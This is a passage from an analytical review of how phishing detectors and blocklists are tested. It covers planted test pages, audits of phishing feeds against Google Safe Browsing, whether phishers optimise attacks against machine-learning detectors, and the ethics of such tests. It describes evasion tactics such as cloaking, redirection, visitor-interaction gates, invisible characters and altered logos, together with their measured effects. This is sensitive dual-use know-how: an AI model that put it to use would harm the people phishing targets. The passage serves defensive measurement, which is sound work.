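Phishers may also have little use for a surrogate if general edits work against many filters. Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that inserted invisible characters into financial words such as "funding" so that mail filters would not recognise them. Like the black-box edits that did best against TrafficLight, this kind of edit isn't tied to one model. Microsoft found the campaign in its own data, so at least one company could recognise the trick. The report doesn't establish how many other filters it fooled.

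A better transfer test would need many more seeds. To measure a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, a tester needs roughly 246 pages that the product catches in their original form. The tester would have to start with about 2,300 phishing pages at TrafficLight's detection rate, or about 1,500 at the 16.3% that *ReDence* reports for Safe Browsing. The product's maker could do this far more easily than an outsider. Proofpoint already runs new models on live mail without letting them affect delivery, and it could run altered copies of known phishing emails through the same models without sending them to anyone.

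## Tests that plant harmless phishing pages on the live internet

A company such as Proofpoint can run altered emails through its own filter in private, but outsiders have to test the live system. To test browser protection, they can put imitation phishing pages online, report them to the organisations that maintain blocklists, and record whether and when browsers start to show warnings. Oest and colleagues developed this method in PhishFarm (2019) and PhishTime (2020), and Pourmohamad and colleagues later used it to study Chrome.

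### How the method works

PhishTime followed these steps:

1. The researchers registered a new domain for nearly every address.
2. They copied PayPal's login page, with the company's permission, but left out anything that would store what a visitor typed.
3. They divided the pages into groups of 54 that differed in one respect, such as which visitors could see the login form.
4. They put the pages online and reported them. Google and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) received the addresses directly, and four other organisations received a made-up phishing email containing the link.
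5. For seven days, their virtual machines recorded when each desktop browser first showed a warning.

The test gives two measurements for each blocklist:

coverage = pages blocked during the test ÷ pages planted

delay = time of the first warning − time of the report

No laboratory test can measure the delay before browsers block a phishing page, because it depends on how quickly a report reaches the blocklist's maker, a crawler fetches the page, a classifier evaluates it and the updated list reaches people's browsers. A planted page tests all these steps, but it doesn't test mail filters because nobody emails the link to a potential victim.

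Planted pages also make it easier to isolate the effect of a report. In *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 real phishing domains to their registrars. The domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 for domains the researchers had not reported. Reporting may have made no difference, or other people may also have been reporting the same domains. With a planted page, the researchers control who receives the address.

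### PhishFarm and visitor filtering

PhishFarm tested visitor filtering, a form of cloaking. Li, He and colleagues point out in *Uncovering Flaws in Anti-Phishing Blacklists for Phishing Websites* that this filtering works because a crawler's visit differs from an ordinary user's. Oest and colleagues put up 2,380 sites and reported subsets of them to ten anti-phishing organisations. They used six visitor rules based on real phishing kits. One was a control that let everyone in, and the others filtered visitors by device, location, network address or ability to run JavaScript.

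The main test, in July 2018, had 1,980 sites. Each of five organisations received reports of 396 sites, 66 for each visitor rule. One of the researchers, Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, summarises the results:

| | Successfully crawled | Blocked in at least one browser | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 97.4% | 49.4% | 126 minutes |
| Filter | 61.4% | 23.0% | 238 minutes |

The paper reports that filtering reduced the likelihood of blocking by over 55% on average, but these figures give a reduction of 53%. If the percentages refer to all the sites, and no site was blocked without being crawled, browsers blocked about 51% of the crawled sites without a filter and 37% of the crawled sites with one. That would mean filtering worked mostly by keeping crawlers out.

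The reduction may have been larger, though. According to Naked Security's *Google-protected mobile browsers were open to phishing for over a year*, the 23% refers only to sites that had been crawled. If the 49.4% does too, browsers blocked 14% of all the filtered sites and 48% of the unfiltered ones, a reduction of 71%.

PhishFarm also found that Chrome, Safari and Firefox showed no blocklist warnings on phones between mid-2017 and late 2018, although their settings implied that the protection was on. Naked Security attributes this to a new Safe Browsing interface meant to save mobile data. Google has since fixed the problem. A laboratory test of Google's classifier could have given excellent results throughout that period, because the fault had nothing to do with how well pages were classified.

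Phishing kits still use the kinds of filter that PhishFarm tested. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found lists of blocked network addresses in 600 kits and checks on the visitor's browser or device in 439. Another 284 kits had no evasion mechanism.

### PhishTime's copies of criminal tactics

PhishFarm's main weakness was that it reported each site to only one organisation. If a browser didn't block a site, the browser's blocklist may have failed to recognise the page or may never have received the address. In APNIC's *Enhancing anti-phishing systems through ecosystem-level monitoring* (2020), Adam Oest acknowledges that the experiments weren't designed to show how well the defences worked as a whole.

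For PhishTime, Oest and colleagues therefore reported most pages to several organisations at once. They began by observing real phishing pages to find out which tactics were worth copying. In January 2019 they examined 4,393 addresses of pages imitating PayPal, reported those that browsers did not yet block, and excluded any that a blocklist caught within two hours. Of the 183 that remained, at least 146 filtered visitors, and 177 had been sent out as links that redirected to the phishing page. Ninety-six went offline without being blocked. Eight of those showed the phishing content only after the visitor did something that crawlers don't normally do.

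Between May 2019 and January 2020, the researchers planted pages that used the same tactics and monitored three blocklists: Safe Browsing, SmartScreen and Opera's. The table shows average coverage and typical delay, in hours and minutes, for Safe Browsing and SmartScreen. For redirected pages, the results are for the final page, not the link that leads to it.

| Tactic | Safe Browsing, desktop | Delay | SmartScreen, desktop | Delay | Chrome and Safari on phones |
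|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 0:57 | 93.2% | 2:48 | 57.8% |
| Filter by device | 100% | 0:55 | 100% | 2:39 | 0% |
| Filter by JavaScript | 88.3% | 1:03 | 100% | 3:30 | 0% |
| Redirection through a link shortener | 86.1% | 2:58 | 88.0% | 12:45 | 25.9% |
| Redirection through another domain | 88.9% | 2:48 | 87.0% | 9:35 | 24.1% |
| The same, plus a filter by network address | 84.3% | 2:43 | 86.6% | 10:01 | 9.3% |
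| Visitor must interact with the page | 0% | – | 7.1% | 3:06 | 0% |

Opera's blocklist caught 60.5% of the pages without evasion on desktop computers and 3.7% on phones.

The averages include September 2019, when PayPal's crawler failed, reducing coverage even of pages without evasion. That failure could explain the entire apparent effect of the JavaScript filter on Safe Browsing. The researchers alternated that filter with the device filter from round to round. If one of the JavaScript filter's three rounds was in September, with coverage at that month's baseline of 64.8% and at 100% in the other two, the average would be 88.3%, which matches the published figure.

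Redirection slowed detection, adding about two hours to Safe Browsing's typical delay and much more to SmartScreen's. Its effect on coverage is less certain, and the differences between the three kinds of redirection are too small to rank them. Writing for APNIC, Oest says that pages with typical evasion techniques escaped detection in 19% of cases. The original paper makes the weaker claim that such pages were "up to 19% less likely to be detected".

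The results for phones were worse. The pages that filtered by device showed their phishing content only on phones. Chrome and Safari blocked all of these pages on desktop computers, where a victim would not have seen that content, but none on phones. Among the major mobile browsers that used Safe Browsing, only Firefox, which checked the full desktop list, blocked them.

Safe Browsing also blocked none of the 324 pages that required interaction. This result is convincing because Oest and colleagues included 54 control pages in the same round, which only filtered visitors by network address. Safe Browsing blocked all 54, so the reports had arrived and Google's crawlers were working. In a separate test of 150 pages described by Doupé, Chrome and Opera again blocked none that required interaction, and Edge blocked 21.

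PhishTime also helps explain why blocklists missed so many of PhishFarm's sites even when the sites had no filter. Safe Browsing blocked 98.1% of the pages that the researchers reported only to APWG, but 16.2% of those they reported only to PayPal. September's failure contributed to the lower figure, but Safe Browsing had blocked only 44.4% of the pages reported only to PayPal in May, before the failure. The average block rate across several report recipients can therefore be low even if the blocklist detects nearly every page it receives.

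### How to interpret blocking delay

A median delay is misleading if it leaves out pages that were never blocked. In PhishTime, pages reported through Google's ordinary web form had a median delay of 38 minutes, compared with 10 hours and 13 minutes for pages reported through Google's browser extension. These medians cover only the blocked pages, and Safe Browsing blocked far fewer of the pages reported through the form. There is no median delay for all the pages reported through the form, because fewer than half were ever blocked.

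A better plot shows the share of all planted pages that a blocklist has caught by each hour. In PhishTime's comparison, the extension's share matched the form's after about five hours and then rose far above it.

How much a delay matters to victims also depends on when they arrive. Suppose one blocklist catches every phishing page after three hours, and another catches 80% after one hour but never catches the rest. If half of a scam's visitors arrive in the first hour and 70% within three, the share who see the page without a warning is

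complete but slow blocklist: 70%

fast but incomplete blocklist: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%

The incomplete blocklist protects more people. If visitors arrive more slowly, with only 5% in the first hour and 15% within three, the complete blocklist does better, leaving 15% of visitors unprotected compared with 24% for the incomplete one. These numbers are invented, and planted pages can't provide real ones because they have no victims. Oest and colleagues instead cite *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) for the estimate that a delay like the one caused by redirection can lead to up to 20% more victims.

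Detection delays from different studies are comparable only if they are measured from the same event. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* gives a median detection time of 16.3 days for domains that phishers registered themselves and 86 days for legitimate domains they had taken over. PhishTime's delays are mostly a matter of hours because they are measured from when the researchers reported each page. If they were measured from domain registration, every delay would be about six months, because the researchers registered their domains that far ahead.

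### Whether Chrome's own model feeds the blocklist

Pourmohamad and colleagues planted pages to test whether Chrome's automatic reports to Google get new phishing pages onto the blocklist even if nobody reports them by hand.

In May 2020 the researchers planted 14 groups of 35 sites and watched them for seven days. The groups differed in whether the address looked suspicious, whether the browser's content model and real-time checks were on, whether the site filtered visitors, and whether the researchers reported the site to Google. In April 2023 they planted another seven groups of 35 and reported none of them. The table combines similar groups.

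| Date | Type of page | Reported by researchers | Visitor filter | Blocked on desktop | Blocked on phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Login | No | No | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| 2020 | Login | No | Yes | 1 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| 2020 | Login | Yes | No | 137 of 140 | 130 of 140 |
| 2020 | Login | Yes | Yes | 173 of 175 | 35 of 175 |
| 2023 | Login | No | No | 57 of 105 | 57 of 105 |
| 2023 | Login | No | Yes | 4 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
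| 2023 | No login form at first | No | No | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

In 2020, Chrome's own detection contributed almost nothing to the blocklist. Only one of the 175 unreported sites was blocked, compared with 310 of the 315 reported ones. Turning off the content model made no visible difference to the reported sites, with 104 of 105 blocked when it was off and 206 of 210 when it was on. But the model had little room to improve coverage, because nearly all of the reported sites were blocked without it.

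It isn't clear whether the model failed to flag the sites or Google's servers ignored the browser's reports. The model's scores would settle the question, but the table of results doesn't include them. All 14 groups came from a single phishing kit, so if the model missed one site, it probably missed most of the others. The 175 unreported sites are therefore much weaker evidence about phishing in general than 175 independent sites would be.

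By 2023 the blocklist included more than half of the unreported login pages that had no filter. Some of this large improvement could be due to the choice of pages, since the later test used three kits. None of the pages was blocked in the first 30 minutes, and only about 10% were blocked in the first hour. The study's median delay of 110 minutes excludes pages that were never blocked.

The browser probably caused most of this blocking, but the 2023 test can't prove it because every group had either Standard or Enhanced Protection turned on. Google might have discovered some of the sites another way, such as through public logs of new security certificates. A group of sites that no browser with phishing protection had visited would have shown how often that happens.

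Visitor filtering still worked surprisingly well, with only 4 of the 70 filtered sites reaching the blocklist. A model in the browser examines the same page the victim sees, so a filter aimed at crawlers shouldn't fool it. Perhaps Google's crawler has to load the phishing page before Google lists the address. In that case, the person using the browser might get a warning while everyone else remained unprotected. In 2020, nearly all the filtered sites were blocked on desktop after a report, perhaps because a report led to more crawling than a signal from one browser.

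The pages without a login form asked visitors to scan a QR code or take some other step first. None appeared on the blocklist, and Pourmohamad and colleagues suspect that Chrome's detection relied too heavily on login forms. That is plausible, but the test used only one kit of this type, and other features of its design may have helped keep it off the blocklist.

### How well planted pages represent real phishing

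Planted pages differ from real ones in ways that could make blocking faster or slower. They have no victims to complain about them, and no wave of spam draws attention to their addresses. They also lack Chrome's reports from ordinary users, unless the researchers imitate those reports. PhishTime's addresses consisted of random English words and gave no hint of PayPal. These differences probably made the pages harder to find or recognise.

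On the other hand, the researchers reported each page as soon as it went up. A real phishing page may be online for hours before anyone reports it, and PhishTime's measured delays don't include those hours. The domains had no good reputation to protect them, whereas phishers sometimes use legitimate sites they have hacked. Oest and colleagues also used the same copy of PayPal's page throughout, so blocklist makers could have learned to recognise its code.

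These biases matter less when comparing two groups of planted pages, because they mostly affect both groups. The two-hour delay from redirection is therefore more reliable than the claim that Safe Browsing typically blocks a simple phishing page within an hour. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because PhishTime reported its pages directly to Google but had no equivalent way to report them to Microsoft or Opera, which had to learn about them from other organisations. This may explain some of SmartScreen's extra delay.

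### Cost and sample size

These tests are expensive because nearly every address needs a new domain. PhishTime needed 2,646 domains, 45 web servers and 40 virtual machines. At an assumed price of $10 each, the domains alone would have cost more than $26,000. They are also hard to reuse, because no address left a blocklist until at least 29 days after the researchers reported it.

The cost limits the size of each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two coverage rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pages needed in each group is about

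*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% requires 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196 pages per group. With PhishTime's 54 pages per group, a single round would be likely to reveal a tactic's effect only if the tactic reduced coverage from 90% to about 69% or lower. The researchers chose 54 to compare blocking speeds. Repeating a group over four rounds gives 216 pages, which is enough only if nothing else changes between rounds.

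Results from groups of 35 are even less precise. Enhanced and Standard Protection differed by only five sites in April 2023, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

### Pages that change little while their delivery varies

PhishFarm and PhishTime mostly varied who could see a page, how people reached it and who received the report. Every PhishTime page looked the same to a visitor who got through. The results provide a lot of evidence about whether a page reaches a classifier, but very little about whether the classifier would recognise an altered version. Attacks built on surrogate models instead change the page's content, on the assumption that the detector will receive it. A high blocking rate for planted pages therefore doesn't show that a blocklist resists those attacks.

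Researchers could adapt the method to test altered pages by planting each one alongside its original. The 2023 pages without a login form are the closest to such a test, but they came from a different kit and had no matching originals. If only half of the originals were blocked, as with the unfiltered login pages of April 2023, researchers would have to plant about 400 pairs, or 800 pages, to get 200 usable pairs. Reporting the pages would leave more usable pairs but would test a different route to the blocklist.

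A limited search found no planted-page studies from 2025 or 2026, though it may have missed some. The April 2023 results predate both of Chrome's language-model checks, so they can't show how those checks affect the blocklist. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes using PhishFarm's monitoring system to track every phishing address that APWG members report, recording how long browsers took to block each page and when it went offline. That would give a much larger and more current sample than planted pages can. But phishers would choose the pages and their tactics, so it would be harder to tell why one page was blocked later than another.

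## Observation of real phishing pages that escape detection

Researchers can also study evasion without planting test pages, because phishers put thousands of pages online every day and some get past detectors. They can collect pages that a detector missed and look for what they have in common, or take addresses from a feed (a running list of reported phishing pages) and check whether live protection blocks them. Criminals made these pages to fool real people, while laboratory attacks and planted pages only imitate such attempts. As with real phishing emails, though, researchers rarely have an unaltered original for comparison.

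### One hundred pages that confused a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether criminals use the kind of attack researchers study, in which software calculates the most effective change to an input. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise imitations of well-known brands.

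In July 2022 this detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and the company's experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority resembled nothing in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues later tested some of the 100 on people and described blurry logos and patterned backgrounds. Ji and colleagues mention stretched logos and company names in a different style. Phishers have known these simple tricks for decades, according to Apruzzese and colleagues.

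The way pages entered this sample limits what we can learn from it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a detector of the same kind at a company they call Sigma. The detector flags a page if it is very confident that the page imitates a brand, and treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low. Only pages in between go into a queue for human analysts. A sample from such a queue contains phishing pages that left the detector unsure, but omits those it treated as harmless.

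We also can't turn the 9,000 pages into a miss rate, because we don't know how many phishing pages the detector examined in total. The pages that confused the visual model may not all have reached victims, since Sigma runs several defences together and another component could have blocked some of them. Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's four-layer spam detector as a second example of this design. Its early layers block attacks at scale, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful.

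For email, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, collected messages that had got past every layer and that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. This is better evidence about whole systems than a queue from one model, but it also has a gap, because nobody reports the most convincing messages.

### Six thousand failures of research detectors

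Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures of visual research detectors by hand and found three main ways that pages escaped:

- Some exploited a weak step in the detector, for example by having no login form.
- Some had logos or screenshots that the model measured as similar to harmless ones.
- Some used simple changes, such as recolouring the logo or leaving it out.

The analysis by Ji and colleagues is better evidence about which changes cause detectors to fail than about what phishers intended. They present these changes as methods that attackers use to bypass detectors, but phishers had little reason to design pages against research detectors that protect nobody. A page may have no logo because its maker was careless or was trying to get past a different detector.

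Rare designs are also largely missing from the dataset. The researchers' crawler could open 6.1 million of the feed's 15.7 million addresses, and the researchers then kept only groups of more than 20 similar screenshots. This filter preserved over 90% of the screenshots and made it practical to check the labels, but it would probably have removed any page tailored to one detector or one victim.

### Whether evasive pages still deceive people

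Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages from Sigma's queue, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants recognised others as phishing. Most of the hundreds of pages Sigma supplied looked poorly made. The researchers deliberately chose both crude and convincing ones, so an average across them would not show how often evasive pages succeed in general. The study also had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison.

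Yuan and colleagues compared how people judge ordinary and evasive phishing pages. They recruited 470 people in the United States and told them that the task was to spot phishing. Half judged ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged evasive ones, including 28 of the 100 pages from the commercial detector and some that the researchers had altered to evade a random forest they had trained. Both groups also saw legitimate pages.

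| Type of phishing page | Share of answers that recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real pages that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory: changed background | 50% |
| Laboratory: extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Laboratory: visible password | 56% |
| Laboratory: spelling mistakes | 85% |

People found the real evasive pages significantly easier to recognise than ordinary phishing (*p* < 0.001), but the evasion may not be the reason. The ordinary pages came from a dataset published in 2018 and imitated 15 brands, while the evasive ones dated from 2022 and imitated eight. The laboratory results are more encouraging for an attacker, since three of the four kinds of change made no significant difference to how well people recognised phishing. Even those who correctly called a page phishing rarely mentioned the change, unless it was a spelling mistake.

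A phisher might still accept a less convincing page if it evades a good detector. Suppose the 12-point difference is real and the altered page always gets through. If the detector catches a share *d* of ordinary pages, the share of visitors deceived is

ordinary page: (1 − *d*) × 49%

evasive page: 37%

Against a detector that catches 90% of ordinary phishing pages, the evasive page deceives 37% of visitors and the ordinary one 4.9%. The two pages are equally effective when the detector catches about 24%. If Chrome's content model were the only defence, the ordinary page would deceive more people (42%), because that model caught only about 14% in the tests described earlier. The deception rates come from people who judged screenshots after being warned to expect phishing, so they are only a rough guide to how many visitors would hand over a password.

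### How long phishing sites stay up

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, tracked 286,237 phishing addresses from APWG's feed over five months. Their crawler visited each address every 30 minutes and stopped after three consecutive failures. The median site stayed up for 5.46 hours, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. The median was 1.76 hours for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook.

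These lifetimes begin when an address appears in the feed, so they leave out any time before someone reported it. Cloaking could also make them too short, because a site that recognised the crawler and returned an error would appear to have gone offline. About 3.2% of the sites came back after three failures in a row.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of about 17 days, while those that changed once had a median of 1.93 hours. They conclude that visual changes help sites evade detection. The comparison doesn't support this, because longer-lived sites have more time to change. A crawler that visits every half-hour needs about 50 hours to record 100 changes. A fairer test would be whether, among sites that survived for, say, two days, those that had changed more by then went on to last longer.

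### Checking a feed against Safe Browsing

Lee and colleagues found that Google's Safe Browsing list included 18.4% of their addresses. Seven other blocklists each included fewer; the highest of these was OpenPhish, with 5.8%. Safe Browsing was much less likely to list addresses that redirected visitors to another page.

The most alarming result is that 83.93% of phishing sites had gone offline before Safe Browsing detected them, but Lee and colleagues describe this figure inconsistently. In one place, it is the share of Safe Browsing's detections that came after the site had gone offline, which would mean that only about 8,500 of the 286,237 sites (3%) were listed while still online. Elsewhere, it is the share of sites that had gone offline by Safe Browsing's average detection time of 108.73 hours. A few very slow detections can raise an average a great deal, and the median was only 5.80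 hours. If the figure is based on the average, it doesn't measure how many sites Safe Browsing listed before they went offline.

The detection times also contain an error. The reported medians are 4.89 hours for ordinary addresses, 5.73 for redirected ones and 5.80 for both together, but the combined median can't be higher than both of the others. I would rely more on the finding that Safe Browsing missed many of these addresses than on the exact delays.

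Even the 18.4% may be too low. PhishTank's list matched none of the 286,237 addresses and PhishStats' list matched only one, which is surprising for two lists devoted to phishing. The lists may cover almost entirely different sites, but small differences in how addresses are written could also have hidden real matches.

### The claim that Safe Browsing missed 84%

The security company Norn Labs reported that Safe Browsing missed about 84% of 254 confirmed phishing sites in February 2026, a figure similar but unrelated to Lee and colleagues' 83.93%. jdup7 (2026) answered questions about the test on the company's behalf in *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. The addresses came from public threat feeds. A person then confirmed each one as phishing, which kept the sample small, and the company made no further selection.

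The sample of 254 addresses is large enough for a rough estimate, although several people in the discussion dismissed the result because they thought it was too small. The 95% Wilson interval for the share missed is 79% to 88%, so a larger sample of the same kind would probably give a similar answer. A more serious concern is that the addresses may not resemble the phishing pages that people visit. Each address counts once in a feed, however many visitors it had, so a blocklist that caught the busiest scams could miss most addresses and still protect most potential victims.

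The timing of the check matters at least as much. Norn Labs checked Safe Browsing when it scanned each site, and jdup7 said that Safe Browsing probably catches close to 0% of attacks at launch and more later. The 84% therefore depends on how soon after launch Norn Labs found each site, and a company that found sites sooner would report a worse result for Google. To distinguish how quickly Safe Browsing blocks sites from how many it eventually blocks, Norn Labs would need to check each address repeatedly and publish the share blocked after each hour.

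The test is much weaker evidence for the company's own product. Its automatic scan caught 238 of the 254 phishing sites but also flagged 6 of the 9 legitimate ones. A second, deeper scan flagged all 263 sites, the same result as a program that labels every site phishing. jdup7 replied that the nine legitimate sites were unusually hard cases because people had submitted them as suspicious, and that the company had left out many legitimate sites that its tools had classified correctly. That is a fair reason not to treat 67% or 100% as the false positive rate in ordinary browsing. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the product beats Safe Browsing, which has to keep false alarms very rare.

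### Why feed audits disagree with each other and with planted pages

| Audit | Phishing or scam addresses | Share that Safe Browsing or a browser using it blocked | Time of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? (2022) | 800 | 28% in Chrome, 85% in Firefox | Soon after discovery, exact times unpublished |
| Lee and colleagues (2025) | 286,237 | 18.4% | Over five months |
| *ReDence* (2026) | Scam sites of several kinds | 16.3% | First check |
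| Norn Labs (2026) | 254 | About 16% | When the company scanned each site |

Three of the audits give similar results, but they checked different kinds of site at different times, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. The gap between Chrome and Firefox in the Which? test is still unexplained, so the range from 16% to 85% can't reflect the quality of Safe Browsing alone.

Safe Browsing did far better on PhishTime's planted pages, but the researchers had reported those to Google, whereas many of the addresses in a feed may never have been reported to it. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google misses pages in APWG's feed because Google isn't an APWG member and lacks access to the data. But in PhishTime, Safe Browsing blocked nearly all the pages that the researchers reported only to APWG. Google may have lost access since then. Or it may still receive the addresses, but its crawlers can't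 reach the phishing content on real sites, many of which use cloaking.

An audit that recorded whether Google's crawler had visited each page would help distinguish these explanations. Normally only Google or the phisher has that information for a real phishing site, but researchers who plant a page can find it in their own server logs.

### Whether phishers use optimised attacks

One of the two claims in the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients is that phishers can get past detectors with simple changes. The evidence for this is good, and the 100 commercial pages and Ji and colleagues' 6,000 failures both include many examples. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, two of the top three teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues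 argue from this that an attacker's time matters more than the number of queries, which is what researchers usually count.

The other claim, that phishers don't use optimised attacks, has much less support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about attackers of network intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new observations of attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title. They call the absence of gradient attacks a *probatio diabolica*, a fact practically impossible to prove, and write, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

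The search could easily have missed optimised attacks. A successful attack might lower the detector's confidence so much that the page never enters the queue for human review. If the page did enter the queue, the change might be too small to notice in a screenshot. Even if the 100 pages had been a random sample of the 9,000 and the inspection had been perfect, finding no optimised attacks would still be compatible with a true share of up to 3.7%, or about 330 pages that month.

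Attackers can also optimise without gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. Montaruli and colleagues' query attack worked much like this. Someone inspecting the final page might think the attacker had guessed well.

The best argument that such attacks have been rare is the effort they require. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that the calculation takes little computing power, and that the hard part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious common signature. The attack on Chrome's image model fits the point about calculation, since it took under 11 minutes per page on an ordinary processor. If the comment is right, these attacks have probably become easier since 2023, because language models can now do much of the programming and vary the results. Tan and colleagues' email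 attacks show that software can automate the work, but not that criminals do so. Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear prompt injections against detectors.

Phishers' incentives probably matter more than the price of the tools. A phisher gains little from an optimised attack on a detector that misses most ordinary pages. If detectors get better at recognising stretched logos and unfamiliar designs, simple tricks will stop working and more elaborate attacks will become worthwhile. The 2022 observations are therefore a poor basis for predicting what phishers would do against a much better detector.

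A detector's maker could look for optimised attacks more directly by running missed pages through the detector again with a slight blur and having analysts examine those it now detects. Roh and colleagues found that a slight blur undoes many tiny calculated changes to an image. A stretched or missing logo, however, would still hinder detection after blurring. The sample would need to include pages that the model had classified as harmless with high confidence and that users later reported, since those are missing from the queue. This test would miss changes designed to survive blurring, but it would find optimised attacks better than inspecting screenshots by eye.

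## Who can be harmed by tests on live detectors

Researchers who plant their own phishing pages, send test emails or publish a way past a detector give other people something new to deal with. Few of those people have agreed to take part or even know that a test is happening. Studying phishing pages that criminals have already put online doesn't add to the number of pages that defenders have to handle.

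### How a test could hurt someone

Suppose a tester plants a copy of a bank's login page and reports it to several blocklist makers. Nobody emails the link to the bank's customers, but security companies and researchers share reports of phishing addresses, so strangers may still open the page. One of them could mistake it for the real thing and type a password. Even if the page stores nothing, as in the PhishTime study by Oest and colleagues, a visitor who later realised it was fake might spend an evening changing passwords and calling the bank. Test addresses can also stay on blocklists for weeks, so anyone who took over such a domain too soon could find browsers warning people away from it.

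A leaked method could affect anyone the detector protects, while a planted page can only affect people who come across it. Miao and colleagues put the number of Chrome users at five billion. They left sensitive details out of their paper on evading Chrome's image model to keep criminals from using them, but they described the stages of the attack and put their dataset in a public repository. A skilled reader could probably work out at least some of the missing details.

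Tests on live detectors take up time that analysts could spend on real phishing pages. The extra load from PhishTime was small, about 318 pages a month over nine months, or about 0.3% of the peak of 113,000 phishing attacks a month reported to APWG in 2018. But evasive pages may need more attention than ordinary ones. If one report in ten reached a person and took ten minutes to check, each organisation that received all 2,862 PhishTime pages would have spent about 48 hours checking them. The one-in-ten and ten-minute figures are guesses, since no such organisation has published its own.

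Test pages can also end up in training data. A detector that learned from thousands of copies of one PayPal page might get better at recognising that page but not phishing in general. An altered page that fooled the detector could do more damage if the detector's maker then stored it as an example of a legitimate page. A few thousand test pages would hardly matter in a feed of millions of addresses, but PhishTime's pages would make up 11% of the phishing examples in a research dataset the size of PhishLang's. A limited search found no documented case of this harm, but outsiders would struggle to detect one.

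Hosting companies have to answer complaints about pages on their servers, and a bank that finds a copy of its site will treat it as an attack and may pay someone to take it down. Other customers of the same host could also be harmed. Oest and colleagues note that when phishers use a hacked site, blocklist makers have to avoid blocking its legitimate pages along with the phishing pages. A tester who borrowed space on a shared domain would create the same problem. PhishTime used its own domains and servers, and PayPal had agreed to the copies of its site.

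Leaving detectors untested can also harm people, although nobody can identify them individually. During the gap in mobile protection that PhishFarm exposed, phone users who reached a blacklisted phishing page did not see the warning their browser should have shown. After Oest and colleagues reported the gap to the companies, protection on phones and desktops became more consistent.

### The Menlo principles applied to PhishTime

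The best-known ethical framework for this kind of research is *The Menlo Report*, by Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012). The US Department of Homeland Security funded the report, which grew out of sixteen months of workshops with computer scientists, lawyers and others. It adopts three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules on medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth. PhishTime is a useful test case for these four principles because it studied blocklists and recruited no participants.

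The first principle, respect for persons, means that people take part in research only if they choose to, after someone has explained the risks. It also covers people who aren't the targets of a study but feel its effects. In PhishTime, these were any passers-by who found a page and the staff who handled the reports. A notice on the page asking for consent would have ruined the test, because crawlers would have read it too. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if four conditions hold:

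- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare.
- The study would be impracticable without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, people receive an explanation afterwards.

A page that discards whatever visitors type arguably meets the first three. Researchers could meet the fourth by showing an explanation to anyone who submits the form, although a crawler that fills in forms would also receive it.

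Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the likely harms and benefits for everyone affected, but it doesn't require researchers to eliminate every risk. Dittrich and colleagues advise judging risks against those people already face in ordinary use of the internet. By that standard PhishTime did well, because anyone who came across one of its pages lost less than they would have on a real phishing page. The test also brought a benefit by exposing the failure of PayPal's crawler, which PayPal then repaired. Beneficence also requires a plan for accidents, such as a list of people to contact if a page starts attracting real visitors.

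Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. PhishTime imitated only PayPal, the one company with which the researchers were able to collaborate. Dittrich and colleagues consider it acceptable to choose an organisation because it is willing to cooperate, and they distinguish this from choosing one for convenience. PayPal also got one of the most direct benefits. The test also made work for Google's crawlers and APWG's systems, though Google and APWG had less say in it.

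The same principle applies to publication. Dittrich and colleagues point out that the balance depends on time, because criminals may exploit a published weakness faster than defenders can fix it. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose phishing pages get 10,000 visits a day, a detector normally warns on 60% of them, and a new evasion method defeats it 80% of the time. If a share *a* of the visits are to pages that use the method,

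extra visits without a warning per day = 10,000 × *a* × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4,800*a*

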